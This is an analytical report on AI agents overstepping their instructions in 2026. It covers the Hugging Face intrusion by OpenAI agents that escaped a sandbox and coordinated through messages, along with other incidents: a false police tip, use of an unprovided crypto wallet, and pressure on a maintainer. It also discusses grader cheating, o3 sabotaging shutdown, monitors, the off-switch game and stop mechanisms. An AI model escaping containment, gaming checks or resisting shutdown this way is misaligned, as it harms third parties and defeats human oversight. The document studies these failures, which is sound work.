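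Memory can make such a change last longer. Shao and colleagues had an agent handle simulated customer service for 100 rounds, and its behaviour was stable until it suddenly became unsafe at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to offer refunds freely. The simpler explanation is that it still aimed to satisfy customers and had learned a bad way to do so, rather than that it had acquired a new goal of giving refunds. If so, deleting the memory should fix the problem. A new goal in the weights would be more worrying because it would survive a cleared memory, but the experiments on weights tested only for safe behaviour, not for new goals.

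### Using AI to improve safety

The same automation can also help make models safer. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces a model's failures, such as sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with its user), by training the model further. In April, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether models that help build their successors could also help align them.

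A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, one at a time, including deception, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark the score was

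share of gap closed = (result after − result before) / (1 − result before)

so a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap. An evaluator combined three to five benchmarks in a way that gave zero overall if any one of them failed to improve. It rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its safety training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version.

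The comparison with people is much weaker. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures the researchers covered. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts and so benefits from luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic's most eye-catching figures, 85% for the agents on deception and 20% for people, also compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference, but every agent had already read the human literature.

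The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, but it ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the main study's agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That is the most important test for a system that keeps changing, because the Absolute Zero models became less safe while practising harmless programming exercises. If the gains fade, a developer could rerun the automated repair after each update. This would help only with failures that have a benchmark, and goal drift was not among the ten.

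## When agents go beyond what they were asked to do

An agent can overstep its instructions without changing itself or losing its assigned goal. Suppose the speed-up agent has run out of useful edits and the script still takes 120 seconds. It finds a password that another team left in a shared file, uses it to run the script on that team's faster chips, and cuts the time to 40 seconds. Every check passes. The engineer hadn't thought to forbid using other teams' chips.

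Her agent illustrates an argument with four premises: people state goals incompletely; a capable planner finds means they did not foresee; some of these means, such as access, computing power and freedom from interruption, help with almost any goal; and training does not reliably stop agents from using them. If all four hold, some agents will sometimes take access or resources that nobody offered them. An agent can do this without setting its own goals or meaning harm; the speed-up agent, for example, is only trying to make the script faster.

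### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case comes from July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The instructions told each agent to use a particular weakness in the software and said that any other approach would fail. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it left out many of the safeguards it applies to its products.

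Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many found ways around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages. On 10 July, one agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few days, agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for its messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

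Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI could have acted much earlier, because one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp how significant this was.

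OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

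The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had produced them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour:

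| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. The main one was to understand the scorer for about 60 agents and to find solutions for about 30, though the two are hard to separate because a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both how the scorer worked and a solution. In its own account, OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. The investigators had to leave the classification to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They did not check its labels in detail, and they warn that it may have described the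 agents too charitably.

The agents that aimed to help others had moved furthest from their assigned goal, since the benchmark's instructions did not include helping others. That aim was the closest thing to a new goal in the incident, but the agents picked it up from one another's messages. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication arose because it trains agents to work together.

Nobody has found signs of malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical review told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In Scientific American, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejects the word "rogue": "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He is right about the motive, but the agents didn't use the method their instructions specified.

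### How well the four premises hold up

Ordinary requests leave much unsaid. In August, ASD (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, commented on an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had not told it to leave other customers alone, and few people would think to give that instruction.

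A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but it may still not know what people find acceptable. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber says that such a system "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted". This may explain what happened at the gym. But many of the Hugging Face agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, and Wijk and colleagues saw none conclude that it was part of the task.

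Agents have also ignored limits that people spelled out. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) lists three cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying, and submitted a federal form against their instructions. Incomplete goals therefore explain only some of the incidents, so clearer instructions would not prevent all of them.

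The second premise, that planners find unforeseen means, describes much of what makes agents useful, including the speed-up agent. A developer can try to keep this inventiveness and use a sandbox to block harmful options, but that works only while the sandbox has no weakness the agent can find. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents still got out through flaws that nobody there had known about. OpenAI also noticed that some agents tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning, plausibly because they had run out of ordinary ones.

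Agents can pursue a goal in harmful ways without breaking into anything. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. A sandbox offers little protection against an agent that has permission to publish.

Theorists use the term "instrumental subgoal" for a step that helps with many different goals. Extra computing power would help an agent speed up a script or forecast sales, and it can do neither if somebody switches it off. Omohundro's argument about goal preservation has the same form. But a step can be useful without being worth the trouble. Say that an agent succeeds with probability p₀ if it keeps to permitted means and p₁ if it takes extra access. Let V be the value of success and c the cost of taking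 the access, including the time it uses and any penalty. Taking the access pays only if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

Let V be 1 and c be 0.05. If the speed-up agent has a 95% chance of reaching its target by editing the script and a 97% chance with the other team's chips, using the chips would gain it 0.02, which is less than c. But if no edit can reach the target, p₀ is zero, and even a 10% chance with the chips would gain it 0.10, which is more than c. The inequality suggests that an agent will rarely have reason to seek extra access on a short, easy job, and will have much more reason when the permitted route is blocked and it has time to spare, although language models don't act by solving it.

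OpenAI's evidence fits this well. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 were probably impossible to solve by the permitted route, since the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be solved that way.

There is less evidence that agents try to avoid interruption. In a 2025 experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. By contrast, some Hugging Face agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin or end their own runs, because the results might help other agents. One still had a very large budget but reasoned that it had little to lose, because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

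Training could in principle remove the problem by making c large. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This may work, but it depends on graders noticing when an agent breaks the rules, and they have missed a lot. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a research task in June in which an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused it access. The model repeatedly questioned in its reasoning whether this was ethical, yet the automated grader marked some of the responses correct. In another case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

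When training rewards cheating that goes undetected, models are likely to cheat more. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that this contributed to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's review supports his view. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, attempts to find hidden files and probe the surrounding systems became more common, and the training then reinforced them. The fourth premise therefore looks well supported for models of mid-2026. It is not yet known whether better graders will change that.

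### Bad tests, training or disregard for limits

The incidents might be due more to careless testing than to the agents themselves. The Hugging Face agents ran without ordinary safeguards, and many of them could not solve their tasks by permitted means. When OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and standing instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by more than a hundredfold.

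Anthropic's first disclosure, made on 30 July, also fits this explanation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Claude models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. An agent in such a test is supposed to attack something, so if someone mistakenly connects the test to the real internet, the agent may follow its instructions but attack the wrong target. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) says that Meta's models also left a controlled environment, but it is an AI-generated summary of news reports and therefore much weaker evidence than a company's own account.

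Some cases can't be explained by careless security testing, because the task had nothing to do with hacking. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. As far as officials knew, it had not reached anyone's personal Medicare information. OpenAI notified the Australian government, and the case became public in September.

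On 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not provided and made a payment from it to complete its task. The model first questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". According to Forlini, OpenAI discovered this in September and disclosed it in October.

Agents may also overstep because something, sometimes the prompt, has made them too persistent. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an October experiment in which the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents went looking for administrator credentials and private records on Epoch AI's live website, and some posed as its staff.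 In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch AI had set up. Both organisations published accounts of the incident. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

With a prompt like that, the experiment can't show what training contributed. OpenAI's data are more informative because unauthorised communication and complex cheating both rose during training, but this is a correlation within one training run. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. OpenAI left these questions out of the July investigation. A direct test would train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the faulty grader and one with a grader that catches the cheating, then give both the same impossible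 tasks.

The third explanation is that the agents recognised a limit and went ahead anyway. The Hugging Face transcripts contain a lot of evidence for this. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

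The limits had some effect on the agents. One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another objected when a third proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, saying this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent dropped the idea. "Disregard" is therefore too strong a word if it means that the agents gave the limits no weight, though they usually gave more weight to finishing the task.

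These explanations are compatible. Training can make a model tend to ignore limits, and a badly designed test can give it the chance to do so. Measuring how much each contributes requires changing one thing at a time. The rerun with ChatGPT's scaffold changed both the instructions and the control software, so it shows that the set-up matters enormously, but not that the model itself had become safer.

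OpenAI strengthened its controls over the summer, but repairing the set-up did not end the incidents. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and asked an outside chatbot a question, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, reported the incident within days, and paused other work with its most capable models. The first repairs were not good enough, but OpenAI was still upgrading its controls, so the incident doesn't prove that every set-up would have failed.

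### How often it happens

No single figure exists for how often agents cheat or exceed their authority, because testers count different things under different conditions. Two recent measurements come from METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The METR figure is taken from URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary of METR's report, so it needs some caution. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives AISI's results. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. The last row in the table is from Anthropic's study of automated alignment research.

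| Tester | What it counted | Rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Successful runs that involved cheating | At least 16% | Tasks of eight hours or more |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Completed attacks that nobody had requested, on targets outside the task | 29.2% | Simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 6.3% | The same test |
| Anthropic, mostly Claude Opus 4.8 | Transcripts with an attempt to cheat | About 2.4% | Research tasks, with a Claude model as the monitor |

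METR's figure also implies that cheating can inflate an agent's success rate. If an agent appears to complete 50 of 100 long tasks and 16% of those successes involved cheating, it completed only 42 without cheating.

Astra and Sol are the most directly comparable models in the table because both took the same test. Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's, but Astra wasn't necessarily more willing to attack. AISI counted completed attacks, and a weaker model may try and fail. The 29.2% rate also applies to a pre-release model without its usual protection, so readers shouldn't expect a similar rate from the public version.

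A low rate of overstepping in tests is harder to interpret than a high one, because an agent may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models can often tell. Suppose an agent oversteps in 10% of real jobs and 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it would overstep in only 1% of tests. Testers could not distinguish it from an agent that oversteps 1% of the time everywhere, although it oversteps ten times as often in real jobs.

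Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. The Hugging Face agents knew they were being evaluated, and much of what they did was meant to beat a scorer they had read about. An agent might also attack a simulated company because it thinks the scenario is an exercise. A bad test result therefore doesn't reliably show how an agent would behave in ordinary work either. But Hugging Face's servers were real, so the agents' belief that they were being scored did not protect the company.

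Real incidents avoid some of these difficulties, but the record of them is patchy. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on public reports, so it can't rule out much more severe cases that companies kept quiet or never noticed. By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of which the company had discovered or disclosed months after they happened. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold studied 59 incidents from several companies and found a median delay of 70 days between an agent's first action and the disclosure. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

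OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. After outsiders revealed that its agents had written to several websites, the company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Those standards would be more useful if they also covered how many jobs the agents had done. Nineteen incidents would mean that agents overstep in about 2% of jobs if they had done a thousand long jobs, but in only about one in 500,000 if they had done ten million.

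## What human oversight requires when agents run for days

Human oversight means people can understand, correct and stop a system soon enough to make a difference. Suppose the engineer starts the speed-up agent on Friday evening, lets it edit the code of a live training run, and comes back on Tuesday morning. Her company can oversee the agent during that time only if four conditions hold.

Someone has to be able to see what the agent is doing, for instance through a log of its commands that the agent can't edit. They also have to understand what they see. The log might show a change in how the script rounds numbers, but only someone who knows the model well would realise that tiny errors could build up over weeks. They need a way to intervene before the damage becomes permanent, and the authority and incentive to do so. A junior colleague who spots the change on Sunday may lack permission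 to halt an expensive run, or may expect more blame for halting it needlessly than for halting it late.

Meeting three of the conditions is not enough. OpenAI had warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, but its staff didn't realize in time how serious they were.

### When to check

The engineer could approve every action before the agent takes it. If the job takes 300 actions and she needs two minutes for each, approving them would take ten hours, and the agent would have to wait whenever she sleeps. She could still miss harm that comes from a combination of actions, because, as OpenAI observed in July, each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the whole sequence. For example, reading a shared file, copying a line from it into a settings file and running a script on another machine are all ordinary steps, but together they could amount to using another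 team's password.

She could instead approve only risky actions, such as installing software or using a new password. This saves most of her time, but somebody has to decide in advance what counts as risky. In an internal OpenAI test, a model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. It also published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, because the rules of the contest it was working on required it. Publishing code there is routine for a coding agent, so a general list of risky actions might well leave it out. The limit also has to be part of the agent's permissions, as an executive at the invoicing company Basware argues in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*. In his example, an invoice-processing agent can read a supplier's record but can't change the bank details in it. If it tries, the system stops it and passes the case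 to a person.

People can supervise an agent without interrupting its work. Nobody can watch a log for a whole weekend, so in practice another model reads it and alerts a person to possible problems. In August, OpenAI said such monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and that it expected to pause a run if nobody had cleared an alert within 30 minutes. That is a sensible default, because the run stops even if everyone is asleep. But false alarms could take up a lot of staff time. If the agent takes 10,000 actions over the weekend and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have to clear 100 false alarms, each within 30 minutes, day or night, to keep the run going.

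The least demanding option is to review the work afterwards. On Tuesday the engineer reads the finished changes, runs her own tests and undoes whatever she dislikes. This works well for a disposable copy of the script, but not for actions that nobody can undo. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. The engineer also cannot take back private data that the agent has sent elsewhere, and the finished code may not show that the data was sent.

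She can combine these methods. For the weekend run, she might require approval for new passwords and for changes to the live run, have a monitor watch everything else, and read the remaining edits on Tuesday.

### Review capacity

Now suppose the company replaces the single agent with a team of agents that makes 400 changes a day. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, reviewing everything takes

400 × 15 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

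a day. If one person can review carefully for five hours a day, the company needs 20 reviewers.

A team with only two reviewers can examine 40 of the day's 400 changes carefully or spend a minute and a half on each. If four of the 400 are harmful and the reviewers pick 40 at random, they have about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of seeing at least one of the four. A program that selects the riskiest 40 should do better, but if it selects three of the four harmful changes, one still goes in unread every day.

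*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the average active developer was producing about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with.

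| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Nearly all of the decline was in reviews where somebody commented. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before.

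The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures are even less informative about oversight of agents, because developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may see smaller changes.

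It seems more likely that the volume of code left reviewers with less attention for everything than that they were careless about AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them.

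The pattern is similar in public AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from certain prolific contributors rather than from AI-written code as such. Open-source projects may review code less strictly. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review, and those from contributors with little stake in the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

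### Approving without judging

A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, or may not have been paying attention. Experiments can distinguish these cases by giving people recommendations that the experimenters know are wrong. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so expertise helped a lot, but even experts often followed wrong suggestions.

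Software reviewers may do better or worse than radiologists, but they face the same temptation and often have less time. The Basware executive says a person who gets a few hundred recommendations by lunchtime, with no explanations, is only clicking. He thinks reviewers need to know why a case has reached them, have enough time to examine it, and be free to refuse. His company sells software for such processes, but his advice matches the findings of He and colleagues. The company they studied measured success by merged pull requests, so refusing one worked against the target, and the loss of careful review did not show up in the measure.

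A company can estimate its reviewers' error rate by planting known faults among the changes and counting how many the reviewers approve. That rate also affects whether an agent has any reason to defer to them.

### The off-switch game

Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a way to avoid this, using an agent that tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. The agent moves first. It can bypass human oversight and act, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who then allows the action or switches the agent off.

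Suppose the speed-up agent is considering lower-precision arithmetic for the live training run. There is a probability of 0.8 that the change is worth +10 to the engineer and a probability of 0.2 that it ruins the run, which is worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting without asking is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If the agent defers and the engineer always judges correctly, she allows the change when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If she errs at rate e, she blocks a good change or allows a bad one that often, and deferring is worth

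0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. With the same payoffs, the highest error rate at which deferring still pays falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident:

| Agent's probability that the change is good | Deferring pays if the engineer errs less than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 2.0% of the time |
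| 100% | Never |

Overconfidence is therefore dangerous. If the engineer errs 10% of the time and the true chance that the change is good is 80%, deferring to her yields 6.8 on average. An agent that believes the chance is 99% will bypass her and get an average of 4.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that an agent overseen by people with imperfect judgement will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, though. If the engineer errs 40% of the time, deferring is worth 3.2, so even the agent with 80% confidence does better by bypassing her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain agent has a strong incentive to defer but is too inefficient to be useful. If the delay and attention each question requires reduce the payoff by 1, the agent in the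 example should defer only to someone who errs less than 25% of the time.

The basic game also has only one decision, and the 2025 paper leaves repeated play as an open problem. Repeated play matters for an agent that runs for days because every question adds to the engineer's workload. The added work may make her more error-prone, which would give the agent less reason to ask the next question.

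A more serious criticism is that the game assumes the agent treats the person's decision as evidence about what is good. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a programming error in how the agent represents human preferences can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Current language models don't calculate these values, so the game can't predict how they will behave. It is more useful as a design goal, since it gives developers a reason to build agents that accurately estimate their own uncertainty.

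### OpenAI's stop mechanism

Until developers can rely on agents to defer to people, they need a switch that works without the agents' cooperation. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November 2026, describes one for the company's research systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* explains how it works. Control Room gives each new job an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, which runs the model. The engine checks the number with Control Room and refuses the request if somebody has stopped the job.

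This suits agents, because an agent needs a new reply from the model before each step. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because its research code is decentralised and changes too often to hold critical protections. Any job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests.

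OpenAI says that any job stops making progress within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an order to stop it. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, and the company hopes to reduce the delay to zero. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped jobs.

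The system cuts off the model's output but may leave other programs running. If the speed-up agent has already started a program on another company's server, that program can keep running without the model.

A fast stop is also no use until someone notices the problem. The time an agent has to do damage is

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

In July, about ten days passed between when an agent found the Hugging Face credentials and when OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind the intrusion. Cutting the last term from 35 seconds to zero would have made no practical difference. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, suggests measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. He also thinks it is crucial to inspect agents' reasoning, because agents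 can get around external safeguards. But the reasoning that models write before they act has tended to become harder for people to read.

The stop is one of several safeguards. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed the others as alignment (training models to behave as intended), sandboxing, monitoring, and blocks on particular actions. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company concluded from the July attack that it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone. It now keeps the environments where it trains its leading models off the live internet, behind several layers of isolation. But once OpenAI's staff start using a model, it may have access to the internet, Slack and internal code. At that stage, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring for attempts to get around restrictions or leak data.

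OpenAI has also shown that it will stop even when this delays its work. After the September incident, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The pause is better evidence of authority and incentive to stop than a description of a switch, but it is unknown whether OpenAI would do the same if a competitor were about to overtake it.

### The case against full autonomy

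Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, all then at Hugging Face, argued in February 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They graded systems by how much control people hand over, from programs in which a model's output has no effect on what happens next to agents that create and run new code. They examined how each level affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

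A false alarm from 1980 illustrates the value of human judgement. American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

The example is persuasive, but it doesn't show that involving a person is always enough. The officers could consult other warning systems, whereas a reviewer with 90 seconds per change may have only the agent's own summary. On some tasks, a tired or hurried person may even make the outcome worse, as in the off-switch game when the error rate is above one third. The example therefore supports oversight by people with time and independent evidence much more strongly than it supports simply requiring a person to click "approve".

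Others would restrict full autonomy without ruling it out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make containment one of their conditions for it. Zheng and colleagues expect most business agents to stay at the three lower levels of their scale, and want much stronger justification for anything higher. Allowing full autonomy under such conditions seems reasonable for an agent that tidies files in a closed environment, where constant approval would add little. It is riskier for highly capable agents because it relies on containment, which can fail even after testing, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox the company had tested.

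Supporters of autonomous agents also argue that if a company limits its agents' autonomy, it will lose customers to companies that don't. This may well be true, but it is a reason to apply the same limits to every company, and has no bearing on whether full autonomy is safe.

The proposal is also unclear about what it would forbid. If any agent that creates and runs new code counts as fully autonomous, then so do the speed-up agent and the coding agents that many companies already use. Mitchell and colleagues also describe full autonomy more narrowly, as the ability to write and run code beyond the limits people have set. Under that definition, a ban on deliberately building fully autonomous agents would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had set limits and its agents got past them.

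## Limits developers set on autonomy and self-improvement

AI companies also limit themselves, mostly through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards or to a halt. To work, a threshold needs a defined ability, a test for it, a required safeguard, and someone to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

The engineer's company could write one for the speed-up agent. Under it, once the agent can make unfamiliar training scripts five times as fast within a day, it would be allowed to work only on computers with no connection to live training runs. The company would test the agent on ten new scripts before each upgrade, and the head of security would decide whether it had reached the threshold. Any of these parts can fail. The ten scripts might be unusually hard to speed up, somebody might have left a connection open,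 and the head of security might report to an executive who wants the agent on a live run soon.

### How three companies define their thresholds

OpenAI's framework has two levels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a system at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. A system at the Critical level also needs them while the company is still developing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contain comparable thresholds for AI research:

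| Company and level | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Help each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Automate AI research fully, as shown by a superhuman AI research scientist, or by new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months |
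| Anthropic (2026) | Plausibly cause progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | Speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

These thresholds would be reached at very different times. OpenAI's High level concerns how much help each researcher gets, while Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress across the whole company. Cotra estimates that doubling that pace takes about ten times the labour, so a company could give every researcher an excellent assistant and still be far from Anthropic's threshold. A company that had doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

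OpenAI's 2025 framework has no such threshold for autonomy itself. It lists long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards as "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet consider ready for formal levels. The failures in the attack on Hugging Face were close to these categories.

### GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level

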